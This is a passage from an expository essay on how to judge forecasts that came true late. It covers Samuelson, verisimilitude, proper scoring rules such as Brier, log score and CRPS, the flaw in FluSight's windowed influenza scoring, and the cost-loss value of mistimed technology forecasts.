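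The economist Paul Samuelson kept postponing a forecast in this way. The 1961 edition of his textbook showed the Soviet economy overtaking the American one between 1984 and 1997. He pushed the date back in later editions, and by 1980 it was between 2002 and 2012, according to *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a statistics blog. He didn't acknowledge the earlier failures and offered little explanation beyond bad weather in the Soviet Union.

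A forecast date can keep moving back without any error if the forecaster expects the same small chance of success each year, but Samuelson's forecast rested on the Soviet economy growing faster than the American one. If the Soviet Union had been catching up, the wait should have shortened. His earliest date for it to overtake the United States was 23 years away in 1961 and 22 years away in 1980, so in 19 years the Soviet economy had barely closed the gap. He should have doubted the growth rates, but he changed only the date.

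The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970) that scientists may protect a theory from a failed prediction by changing one of its assumptions, but that the changed theory should then predict something new, and some of its new predictions should come true. Samuelson could have met this test by explaining what had slowed Soviet growth and what would show that it was about to recover.

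### When does a late success support the theory?

Once the event has happened, a mistimed forecast supports the theory behind it under three conditions.

The optimist gained on the sceptic only because the sceptic had thought the event so unlikely. If all three forecasters had been sure that a computer would win by 1997, its win could not have favoured any of them.

Meeting this condition supports a theory more than it supports a person's general reputation. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) summarises a study by Denrell and Christina Fang of quarterly interest rate and inflation forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Forecasters who had one or two big successes against the consensus got a reputation as sages but were wrong more often than not. Gardner and Tetlock say much the same about hedgehogs, who make many false alarms along with their occasional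 spectacular hits. A single late success should therefore be recorded alongside everything else the forecaster predicted.

**The event came by the route described.** A theory usually explains why something will happen, and that explanation can be wrong even if the event occurs. Suppose the optimist believed a computer would win by copying the strategies of expert players, and thought there was only a 20% chance that any win would come from fast calculation instead. The other two thought each route equally likely. For a win by calculation in the fourth decade, the optimist's probability is 20% of 3%, or 0.6%. The sceptic's is 0.5% and the uncertain forecaster's is 7.5%. The optimist's lead over the sceptic shrinks from 3:1 to 1.2:1, and the uncertain forecaster now leads the optimist by more than 12:1.

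**The forecaster stated the tolerance beforehand.** After an event, anyone can choose a margin wide enough to include it, and a wide margin is easy to hit by luck. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening within ten years and a 55% chance within forty. Giving a probability for each decade states the tolerance most fully, but a range also works, such as the one I. J. Good gave in 1959 for his artificial brain.

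Simon said in a 1998 email that his four predictions had been a success, but this view does badly on these conditions. His case is strongest on the first. There were real sceptics about computer chess, including Hubert Dreyfus, and Deep Blue proved them wrong, but it did so by searching through possible moves rather than using the expert strategies Simon had in mind. Grandmasters did help tune its evaluation of positions, so his route was not completely wrong. The program that proved the Robbins conjecture also worked through equations by brute force and did not imitate a mathematician.

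Simon fails the third condition altogether. He said ten years and gave no range, and chess took forty, so nobody can know whether he would have given the fourth decade 3% or 15%. Deep Blue's win is good evidence that computers could beat the best human players, but Simon shared that view with many people who gave a later date or none. It is poor evidence for his theory of how computers would do it, and evidence against his estimate of the pace. So it is odd that he would have made the predictions again on the same grounds, which had led him to expect the event in a quarter of the time it took.

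Hinton does better in one respect, because he allowed that his forecast might take ten years to come true instead of five. But nobody on stage objected to it, which suggests that the people around him did not expect otherwise. AI also hasn't yet overtaken radiologists at reading images in general, so the claim that he was wrong only about the timing is itself still a forecast.

### Does being close to the truth count for anything in itself?

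The likelihood ratios above don't measure how close a forecast came to the truth, which many people care about. Suppose two more chess forecasters both gave the fourth decade 15%. One put the remaining 85% on the third decade, and the other put it on the first. Deep Blue's victory doesn't favour either, because both gave what happened the same probability. Yet the one who expected a win in the third decade seems to have had a truer picture. Philosophers call this closeness verisimilitude, or truthlikeness, and they disagree about how to define it and whether it has value of its own.

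Karl Popper wanted a definition of closeness to the truth because he thought scientists make progress by replacing false theories with less false ones. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies more truths without implying more falsehoods, or fewer falsehoods without implying fewer truths. In 1974, David Miller and Pavel Tichý separately proved that under this definition no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory.

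If an event happened in 1997, the forecast "1987" implies a truth that "1967" doesn't, that the event came after 1980. But it also implies a falsehood that "1967" doesn't, that the event came in the 1980s. Whenever one false theory implies a truth that another doesn't, it also implies an extra falsehood, because joining that truth to any falsehood the theory implies gives a falsehood that the other theory doesn't imply. A similar argument shows that a false theory which avoids one of another theory's falsehoods also misses one of its truths.

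Tichý and others, including Graham Oddie and Ilkka Niiniluoto, turned to measuring how closely a theory's description of the world matches the real one. Miller objected that the result depends on the words used. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says cold, rainy and windy, and Bob says cold, dry and still, so Ann has one mistake and Bob has three. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the real weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Bob's forecast becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which has one mistake, while Ann's becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which has three.

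Most people feel that "Minnesotan" is a cheat, but it is hard to say why without assuming that some descriptions are more natural than others. This objection applies less to dates, because they come in order. On any scale that keeps the order, 1987 is closer to 1997 than 1967 is. But the scale matters when one forecast is too early and the other too late. Simon forecast 1967 in 1957. If someone else had forecast 2030 that same year, Simon would be slightly closer in years, with an error of 30 against 33. By timing ratio he would be much further away, with an error of a factor of 4 against about 1.8.

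A forecast is harder to grade when it also predicts the method. Someone who said in 1957 that a computer would win at chess in 2030 by raw calculation missed the date by more years than Simon but was closer on the method. To rank the two forecasts, a grader has to decide how many years of error a wrong method is equivalent to, and the facts about chess don't settle that.

It is still reasonable to value closeness. Newton's physics is false, but it is better than Aristotle's. Credit usually goes to the forecaster, though, and a forecast can be close by luck. Someone who picked 1996 by throwing a dart at a calendar would have come within a year of Deep Blue's 1997 victory, but that would be no reason to trust their forecast of the next breakthrough. Closeness is a reason to trust a forecaster only when it comes from an understanding that will work again, and the three conditions above test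 for that better than the size of the error in years does.

Philosophers also dispute whether scoring rules should give credit for being close. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce argued that degrees of confidence should aim at accuracy, and that this explains why they should obey the laws of probability. Philosophers who followed him mostly measure accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019), Oddie objected that moving probability from one false answer to another closer to the truth should always improve the score, and that no proper rule guarantees this. If he is right, no scoring rule can both reward honest reporting and fully reward closeness.

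Jeffrey Dunn, in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules* (2019), and Miriam Schoenfield, in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2022), replied that a proper scoring rule can take closeness into account by giving extra weight to suitable questions. For chess, these might include whether a computer wins before 1967 and whether it wins before 1977. A forecaster who expected the win in the third decade would answer these better than one who expected it in the first. A grader who uses this method still has to decide which questions deserve extra weight, and so how much worse it is to be thirty years early than ten.

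## Can a scoring rule reward near misses and still reward honesty?

A scoring rule can do both, up to a point. For forecasts of dates, the questions that deserve Dunn and Schoenfield's extra weight are about deadlines, and statisticians published a rule based on such questions in 1976. But the more obvious ways of crediting near misses reward dishonesty, and a US government agency used one of them to score influenza forecasts for four seasons.

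### Scoring a single deadline

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. It applies to a yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Vera, the invented analyst from the first section, gave the courts a 35% chance of accepting software transcripts before 2000. They didn't, so she scores 0.35², or about 0.12.

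Squaring the difference between p and o gives a forecaster a reason to report her true belief. Suppose she believes that an event is 70% likely. If the penalty is the absolute difference, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she does better by exaggerating. If the difference is squared, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and still 0.30 for claiming certainty.

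Whatever a forecaster believes, she gets her best expected Brier score by reporting it honestly. If she believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. She can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when, as here, every report except the honest one has a worse expected score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the AI pioneer John McCarthy was the first to state this idea clearly, in 1956.

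The log score is another strictly proper rule. It comes from a 1952 paper by I. J. Good:

log score = ln(probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

Under the log score, a perfect forecast scores ln(1), which is 0, and all others score below zero. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to score −0.61 if she says 70% and −0.76 if she says 90%. If she claims certainty and the event doesn't happen, she scores minus infinity, and her average stays there however well she forecasts later. Metaculus uses log scores, while Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, uses Brier scores.

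When a forecast covers several periods, the log score depends only on the probability given to the period in which the event happened. The two chess forecasters in the previous section both gave 15% to the fourth decade, when Deep Blue won. One put the remaining 85% on the third decade, ten years too early, and the other put it on the first, thirty years too early. Both score ln(0.15), or −1.90. Statisticians call such a score local, and it gives no credit for near misses.

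### Adding up the deadlines

To give near-miss credit, a grader can turn a date distribution into a series of deadline forecasts and add up their Brier scores. The result is the ranked probability score, which *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) describes as sensitive to distance:

ranked probability score = (P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + … + (Pₙ − Oₙ)²

P₁ is the probability that the event happens by the end of the first period, P₂ by the end of the second, and so on. Each O is 1 if the event had happened by the end of the corresponding period and 0 if it hadn't. A lower score is better.

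For the two chess forecasters, the deadlines are 1967, 1977, 1987 and 1997. The one who favoured the third decade was wrong only about the 1987 deadline. He gave an 85% chance of a win by then, for a penalty of 0.85², or 0.72. The one who favoured the first decade gave 85% to a win by 1967, by 1977 and by 1987, so he gets that penalty three times, for a total of 2.17. The rule now ranks the nearer miss as the better forecast, as most people would.

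The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does the same for every possible deadline instead of a chosen few. James Matheson and Robert Winkler published it in 1976:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − O(t))² dt

F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time t, and O(t) changes from 0 to 1 when the event happens. The grader takes the Brier score for each deadline and adds these scores up over time. If time is measured in years, so is the total score.

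CRPS is proper because the Brier score is. An honest forecaster expects the best possible score at every deadline, so no other forecast can have a better expected total. This still holds if a grader counts some deadlines more heavily than others, provided the weights are fixed beforehand.

Vera's original forecast was just "January 2000". Taken literally, this gives 0% to every deadline before that date and 100% to every deadline after it. The courts accepted software in January 2010, so her Brier score is 1 for each deadline between the two dates and 0 for all the others. Her CRPS is ten years, the same as her timing error. Tomas, who said 2020, also scores ten. Bracher, Ray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2021) that CRPS extends the absolute error to forecasts with probabilities.

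Vera does better if she says how unsure she was, because a single date is scored as if the forecaster were certain of it. Her date distribution from the first section scores about 4.5 years, with the probability spread evenly within each period and deadlines counted up to 2030.

CRPS can also be written without deadlines, in a form that shows why a simpler rule fails:

CRPS = average distance from the forecast to the event − ½ × average distance between two dates drawn from the forecast

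The first half, on its own, would reward forecasters for hiding their uncertainty, even though it looks like a natural way to score a near miss. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 60% chance of coming in 2030 and a 40% chance of coming in 2050. If she reports those probabilities, her forecast will be 8 years from the event on average if it comes in 2030 and 12 years if it comes in 2050, so she expects a penalty of 9.6 years. If she leaves out the 40% and puts everything on 2030, she expects a penalty of only 0.4 × 20, or 8 years.

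The second half of the formula corrects this by subtracting half the average gap between two dates drawn from the forecast. For her real forecast that gap is 9.6 years, so the formula subtracts 4.8 and her expected score falls to 4.8. A forecast of 2030 alone has no spread, so its expected score stays at 8.

The correction has a drawback, which bears on Graham Oddie's objection that no proper rule always rewards moving probability closer to the truth. Suppose a forecaster put 80% on 1988 and 20% on 2007 for an event that happened in 1997. His CRPS is 9 × 0.8² + 10 × 0.2², or 6.2 years. Moving half of the 2007 probability to 1988 puts it one year closer to the event but worsens the score to 7.4 years, because even more of the forecast is now on the early side. Moving probability towards the event from the same side always improves CRPS, but moving it across to the other side may not. CRPS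 gives no more near-miss credit than this, which would not satisfy Oddie.

### How influenza forecasters could win by exaggerating

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest, now called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. Each week, teams give probabilities for outcomes such as when the flu season will start, when it will peak, and how many patients will have flu-like symptoms over the next few weeks. Lutz, Huynh and colleagues (2019) report in *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* that the CDC judged the first season qualitatively and used the log score for the second. For the third season, 2015–16, it added a tolerance window.

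Under the new rule, the CDC added the probabilities for the neighbouring weeks to the probability for the right week before taking the logarithm. The CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* gives the example of a team that put 20% on the season starting in week 44, 30% on week 45 and 10% on week 46. If the season started in week 45, the team scored ln(0.6), or −0.51, instead of the ordinary log score of ln(0.3), or −1.20. For the share of patients with flu-like symptoms, the CDC later counted the probability within half a percentage point on either side of the correct value.

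The organisers had good reasons for the window. The CDC often revised its surveillance figures after publishing them, and McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019) say in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* that the window was meant to limit the effect of these revisions on scores. Lutz and colleagues add that officials wanted finely divided forecasts but needed coarser categories to explain them and make decisions. Other supporters said the rule measured "accuracy of practical significance". Few hospital managers, for example, would mind whether a season started in week 45 or week 46.

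For example, a forecaster might think an event is equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 4 and can't happen in any other year. The grader gives credit for any forecast within one year of the actual date.

| Report | Score if the event comes in year 2 | Score if it comes in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% on year 2, 50% on year 4 | ln(0.5) = −0.69 | ln(0.5) = −0.69 |
| Dishonest: 100% on year 3 | ln(1) = 0 | ln(1) = 0 |

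If the event comes in year 2, the window covers years 1 to 3, and if it comes in year 4, the window covers years 3 to 5. Both include year 3. She is therefore sure of a perfect score if she claims to be certain of year 3, the only one of the three years she has ruled out. The ordinary log score would give her minus infinity for the same claim.

Bracher (2021), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions*, proves that this is a general fault. He replaces each probability in a forecast with the average of itself and its neighbours inside the window, which gives a blurred copy of the forecast. With a window of one week on either side, the sum of three probabilities is three times their average, so:

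windowed score = ordinary log score of the blurred copy + ln(3)

The ln(3) is the same for everyone. Because the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster does best when the blurred copy of her forecast is as close as possible to what she believes. The forecast she submits therefore has to be sharper than her belief.

The report with the best expected score can be far from what the forecaster believes. In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance of being the peak and spreads the rest over weeks 3 to 6 in falling amounts. Her best report puts about 91% on week 3 and 9% on week 5, so it favours a week she doesn't think is the most likely. In another, a forecaster thinks week 4 is the most likely, with the probabilities falling on either side. She scores best by reporting 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 and nothing on week 4.

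Bracher then rewrote forecasts that a Los Alamos National Laboratory team had submitted in 2016–17. The rewritten versions had better average scores on all seven forecast targets. For the level of illness one week ahead, the average rose from −0.30 to −0.19, or from 0.74 to 0.83 on the CDC's "skill" scale. Many of the rewritten forecasts consisted of spikes with gaps between them, which would have been of little use to a health official.

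He strongly doubts that any team did this on purpose. He worries that teams often let a computer tune their models to whatever score the contest uses, and that this could produce the same trick without anyone noticing. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*, a paper by several FluSight teams, partly supports him. It reports that most individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, but the combined forecasts were tuned to the windowed one. However, choosing weights for existing forecasts leaves much less room for distortion than rewriting them.

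Bracher published his criticism as a letter in 2019, and some of the forecasters replied. Turtle, Riley and colleagues report in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* (2021) that this exchange led the CDC to count only the observed week or value as correct, starting with the 2019–20 season.

A rule with a tolerance window can be proper if it scores every window as its own yes-or-no question. The FluSight rule is improper because which window counts depends on the outcome. In the invented example, the windows centred on years 2, 3 and 4 cover years 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. The honest forecaster gives them 50%, 100% and 50%. If the event comes in year 2, the answers are yes, yes and no, and her three Brier scores add up to 0.5. The forecaster who claims certainty for year 3 gives all three windows 100% and scores a worse 1, because the event missed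 the last window. The honest forecast again scores better, and the rule still gives credit for being a year out.

The CDC's rule had another, smaller fault. It counted any score below −10 as −10 so that no team could score minus infinity. Bracher and colleagues note that this also makes the log score improper. A probability below about 1 in 22,000 scores the same as zero, so a forecaster may as well report zero and move that probability to a more likely outcome.

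FluSight forecasts later received credit for near misses again, this time under a proper scoring rule. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the weighted interval score for the seasons from 2021–22, when teams were forecasting hospital admissions. Forecasters submit a median and a set of ranges, such as a range that they are 80% sure will contain the answer. The score adds up the widths of the ranges and a penalty for how far the answer fell outside each one. With many ranges, it comes close to CRPS. But it measured closeness in numbers of patients, not in dates.

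The choice of score matters most when every forecast is badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 cases with a narrower one centred on 80, when the real number is 190. The log score slightly favours the first, −9.37 against −9.69, because its wider spread left a little more probability at 190. The weighted interval score, on which lower is better, favours the second, at 88.9 against 105.3 (figures from Bracher, Ray and colleagues' *Correction*, 2022). If the cases were patients who needed beds, a hospital that planned for the second forecast's bad scenario would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 for the first.

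*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for local scores, which give no credit for closeness. Bracher and colleagues cite Winkler's view that local scores suit inference, meaning judgments about which account of the world the evidence supports, while distance-sensitive scores suit many practical decisions. They add that CRPS can seem lenient because a forecaster who gave the outcome no chance still gets a finite penalty.

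### Scoring the three chess forecasters

The previous section's three chess forecasters were the optimist, who put 70% on the first decade; the sceptic, who put 1% on each decade; and the uncertain forecaster, who put 10% to 15% on each decade. The table gives their Brier scores for each deadline, the ranked score (the sum of those Brier scores before rounding), and the log score.

| Forecaster | By 1967 | By 1977 | By 1987 | By 1997 | Ranked score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
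|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2.20 | −3.51 |
| Sceptic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −4.61 |
| Uncertain | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −1.90 |

The uncertain forecaster comes first under both rules, but the rules order the other two differently. The log score puts the optimist ahead because he gave the right decade a 3% probability and the sceptic gave it 1%. The ranked score puts the sceptic well ahead because he was right about three of the four deadlines, and the optimist was badly wrong about those three.

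So near-miss credit has hurt the score of the forecaster who got the direction right. Most of the optimist's probability was twenty or thirty years from the event, too far to count as a near miss. The sceptic's 96% on "later or never" was wrong too, but the scale stops in 1997, so the rule penalises him for it only once.

Suppose the grader adds deadlines in 2007 and 2017, and the sceptic also gave 1% to each of the decades ending in those years. He therefore put 5% on a win by 2007 and 6% on a win by 2017, so the new deadlines add 0.90 and 0.88 to his score, bringing it to 2.71. The optimist had at most 2% of his probability left over, so his score stays at 2.20, which puts him ahead of the sceptic again. The uncertain forecaster still leads, with a score of 0.84 at worst.

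The same thing happens with single dates. Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 has a CRPS of about thirty years. A forecast of "never" made on the same day would have no penalty until Deep Blue won in May 1997, then a penalty of one year for each year after that. The two forecasts are about level if the scale runs to the end of 2026. "Never" scores better if the scale ends earlier, and Simon's forecast scores much better if it runs to 2050.

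Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. No method of ranking avoids this, so it isn't a reason to distrust proper rules in particular. Propriety means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting their beliefs, but it doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts is worse. For a grader, the practical danger is choosing the last deadline after seeing the result, because that choice can decide who wins.

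### Scoring before the event has happened

Many AI forecasts concern events that haven't happened yet, and a grader who waits for all of them may wait for decades. For these forecasts, the earlier sections gave the smallest possible timing error, but a grader can do more when the forecast is a probability distribution over dates.

The log score extends easily. If the event hasn't happened by the grading date, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of all the probability that remains:

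log score so far = ln(1 − F(grading date))

This is the ordinary log score for the outcome "not yet". The table gives it for the chess forecasters at the end of each decade and for someone who was certain that a computer would never win.

| Forecaster | 1967 | 1977 | 1987 | 1997, after the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | −1.20 | −2.30 | −3.00 | −3.51 |
| Sceptic | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −4.61 |
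| Uncertain | −0.11 | −0.29 | −0.51 | −1.90 |
| Certain of "never" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Minus infinity |

As long as the event hasn't happened, any probability a forecaster gave to the years already past counts against her. The forecaster who said "never" gave those years none, so she has a perfect score for thirty years. The uncertain forecaster, who turns out to be the best of the four, trails both doubters throughout that time.

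This doesn't make the rule improper, because a forecaster has to choose her report before she knows what will happen. In 1957 the uncertain forecaster believed there was a 10% chance of a win by 1967. If she reports 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × ln(0.1) + 0.9 × ln(0.9), or −0.33. If she copies the sceptic's 1%, it is −0.47. The sceptic's number would give her the better score nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it would score so much worse that honesty is better on average.

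That average is little help to a forecaster who is judged on one question, or who will be paid only if she ranks first in 1967. She would do better to copy the sceptic. This incentive is the opposite of the one Hoga and Lehmann found, in which forecasters who are scored when the event happens gain by exaggerating the chance of an early date.

A grader can also cut off CRPS at the grading date and add up the Brier scores only for deadlines that have already passed. The grader knows whether the event happened by each of those deadlines, even if it hasn't happened yet, so there is no need to guess. At the end of 1987, the ranked scores for the three deadlines that have passed are 2.20 for the optimist, 0.23 for the uncertain forecaster, 0.001 for the sceptic and 0 for "never".

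The last deadline that counts towards the score has to be the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose a grader in 2030 counts every deadline up to 2100 if the event has happened, but only those up to 2030 if it hasn't. A forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of the event by 2030 and that otherwise it will never come. The later deadlines count only if the event has already happened, so the perfect forecast for each of them is 100%. She therefore does best to move her 50% on "never" to the first day after the 2030 cut-off, where it carries no penalty.

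Medical statisticians have had trouble with this when predicting how long patients will live, because their studies often end while some patients are still alive. Waghmare and Ziegel report that several scores designed for such data, including one based on CRPS, are improper, while the log score of the remaining probability is proper. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, Yanagisawa (2023) found extended versions of the Brier and ranked scores that are proper under certain conditions.

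One of those conditions is that the time when the record stops must be unrelated to the time of the event, after accounting for what is already known about the case. A grader of AI forecasts breaks this condition by deciding to publish a review because a breakthrough seems close or has just happened.

Yanagisawa also deals with grading dates that fall in the middle of a period. Suppose someone grades the chess forecasts in 1972. The optimist gave 20% to the decade from 1967 to 1977 but didn't say how much of that fell before 1972. Yanagisawa's version of the log score is a weighted average of two logarithms, one for the probability of the current period and one for the probability of everything after it. The right weight is the true chance that the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, will come before the period ends, which nobody knows. Shorter periods reduce the problem, and grading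 at the end of a period removes it.

CRPS needs a last date even for events that have already happened, if forecasters may give some probability to "never". A forecaster who gave "never" 2% has a Brier score of at least 0.02², or 0.0004, for every deadline after the event. That adds only 0.04 years to her score over a century, but over unlimited time it makes her score infinite. The same happens to everyone else who gave "never" any probability, so the grader can't compare them. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore define CRPS only for forecasts with a finite average date, which a forecast that includes "never" doesn't have. A last date solves this by combining "never" with "after the last date", but the ranking then depends on which date the grader picks, as it did for the sceptic.

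### Calendar years or proportions?

CRPS in calendar years gives a ten-year error the same penalty whether the forecast was for ten years ahead or fifty. The timing ratio is very different in the two cases, and a grader can build it into CRPS by replacing each date with the logarithm of the number of years since the forecast. If the forecast is a single date, the score is then the absolute value of ln(timing ratio), so an event that takes twice as long as forecast gets the same penalty as one that takes half as long.

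| Forecast | Timing error | Timing ratio | Error on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: computer plays the imitation game well | 25 years too early | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 30 years too early | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| 2016 survey: theorems for top journals | 40 years too late | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 2024 survey: famous open problem | 28 years too late | 0.07 | 2.71 |

Measured in calendar years, the 2024 survey's error was slightly smaller than Simon's. On the log scale, it was about twice as large as Simon's, and Turing's was by far the smallest.

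The log scale is still proper because it is the same as weighting each deadline by one divided by the number of years since the forecast, and a grader may choose any weights in advance. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar choice that epidemiologists face when they score forecasts of case numbers.

The log scale gives the ten years after 1967 about four and a half times the weight of the ten years after 2017. This hurts the chess optimist, who was most wrong early on, and helps the sceptic, whose penalties all come later. In calendar years, the optimist overtook the sceptic once the grader had added two more deadlines. On the log scale, with the sceptic adding 1% every decade, the optimist wouldn't overtake him until the 2070s.

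The log score avoids this choice because it ranks forecasters the same way in calendar time and log time. Switching from one to the other adds an amount to each score that depends only on when the event happened, so every forecaster's score changes equally. A grader who wants to give near-miss credit has to decide what "near" means.

The argument for measuring errors as proportions is strongest when a grader averages many questions with different horizons. If errors are measured in calendar years, one forecast for 2066 that is off by forty years outweighs dozens of good forecasts for next year. Bracher and colleagues warn that scores for longer horizons tend to vary more and can dominate an average. They suggest looking at each horizon separately, which would also work for AI forecasts if there were enough of them at each horizon.

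The argument against proportions is that they exaggerate small errors over short periods. The lawyer in the first section, who waited three months for a ruling instead of one, has an error of ln(3), or 1.10, not far below the 1.39 for Simon, who was thirty years off. The log scale also fails when the event had already happened by the time the forecaster gave a future date for it, as with some of the milestones in the 2022 survey of AI researchers, because the waiting time is negative and has no logarithm.

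A grader can soften the first problem by adding a year to every waiting time before taking logarithms. The lawyer's error falls to 0.14, while Simon's falls only to 1.32. Short errors then count roughly as they do in calendar time and long ones roughly as proportions. The year is arbitrary, but the rule is still proper if the grader chooses it before the forecasts come in.

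## When does a forecast with the wrong date still help anyone?

A forecast with the wrong date can still help people if being unprepared would harm them much more than preparing, and if they keep preparing when the date passes and nothing happens. Scoring rules don't measure this benefit, because they compare forecasts with events and don't account for how people responded. In his 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, Murphy used "quality" for how well forecasts match events and "value" for how much more users benefit than they would have without the forecast.

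*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing decisions. A perfect frost forecast is worth nothing to a farmer who covers the crops every night anyway. Murphy also warned that value doesn't rise in proportion to quality, and that a forecast that looks more accurate on a single measure may even be worth less.

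### When is it worth acting on a forecast?

Meteorologists estimate value with the cost-loss model. A user can pay a cost C for protection against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability p, going unprotected costs p × L on average, so the rule is:

protect when p > C ÷ L

A user whose protection costs a tenth of the loss should act whenever the probability of the loss is above 10%, while one whose protection costs half the loss should wait until the probability reaches 50%. If the forecast is 30%, only the first user should act.

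A forecaster who says only "yes" or "no" decides for every user how likely an event must be before they act. Palmer and Richardson compared two forecasts of summer rain in Europe in 2014. One came from a single detailed run of a weather model, and the other gave the probability of rain as the share of many runs that produced it. The single run had no value for users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios, who would have done better by relying on how often it usually rains. The probabilities had more value than the single run at every ratio.

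Palmer and Richardson also explain that the continuous ranked probability score from the previous section, measured relative to an unskilled forecast's score, equals the forecast's average value across all cost-loss ratios and thresholds. A forecaster who scores well is therefore useful to the average user. But few real users are average. The model also assumes that users can protect themselves as soon as they decide to, whereas preparing for a new technology can take years.

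### Five years early or five years late

Suppose a port has to prepare for crewless ships. Preparation takes three years, and both preparing and staying ready afterwards cost 1 unit a year. If the ships arrive before the port is ready, the port loses 10 units. The managers trust whatever forecast they have and start work three years before the forecast date.

| Forecast and response | Years of preparation | Ready in time? | Total cost at 1 unit a year | At 1.5 units | At 0.2 units |
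|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 3 | Yes | 3 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Five years too early, port stays ready | 8 | Yes | 8 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Five years too early, port gives up two years after the date | 5 | No | 15 | 17.5 | 11 |
| One year too late | 2 | No | 12 | 13 | 10.4 |
| Five years too late, or no forecast | 0 | No | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At 1 unit a year, the forecast that was five years too early saves the port 2 units. The one that was five years too late has the same timing error but saves nothing, because the port hasn't started work when the ships arrive.

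A too-early forecast is worse than no forecast when preparation costs more than 1.25 units a year. At 1.5 units, the port that acted on the forecast spends 12 units. The forecast is also worse than none if the loss is below 8 units, or if it is more than seven years too early. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 on Geoffrey Hinton's advice would probably have been worse off too, because it would have been short of staff for years.

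Under these assumptions, a forecast one year too late is worse than one five years too late, because the port spends two years' money and still isn't ready. Any scoring rule that gives near-miss credit would rank them in the opposite order. The result depends on partial preparation being useless. If each year of work cut the loss by a third, the forecast one year too late would cost the port only about 5.3 units.

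The port would do better still with a forecast that gave the probability of each possible date. Suppose the ships are equally likely to come in 2030 or 2040. Managers who hear only "2030" will spend 8 units on average, and those who hear only "2040" will lose or spend 6.5. Managers who hear only the average date, 2035, do worst, at 9 units, because they start preparing too late for 2030 and too early for 2040. Managers who know both dates are possible can prepare for 2030, stop if nothing happens, and start again in 2037, for an average of 4.5.

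Forecast users would also gain from regular updates. *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) models a user who gets a new forecast every period and pays to change course, with disproportionately higher costs for large changes. Accuracy at short range was often worth more than accuracy at long range, even when changing course was expensive and the distant future very uncertain. Millner and Heyen applied the model to 45 years of Atlantic hurricane track forecasts. Errors had fallen most at long range, but for many users the smaller improvements at short and medium range accounted for most of the added value.

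For the port, a forecast with a date five years too late does no harm if the forecaster corrects it at least three years before the ships arrive. The 2024 survey about AI and famous mathematical problems did not meet this condition, because the first solution came less than two years later.

### Knowing what but not when

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks individuals can do very little with a technology forecast that lacks a reliable date. In *Timing Technology*, first drafted in 2012, he looks back at Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab and finds the researchers' expectations remarkably accurate, from the spread of broadband to the importance of pocket-sized computers. Yet few of the researchers got rich, because they were some years too early or too late and other people made the money.

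Pets.com sold pet food online and its shares fell to almost nothing, but Chewy, which does much the same, had billions in revenue when it filed to go public in 2019. Engineers foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, decades before screens and computers were good enough for it. Branwen argues that waiting for proof is no safer, because by the time an idea obviously works, somebody else has already won the market. A founder faces ruinous costs each year and gets no reward for being ready late.

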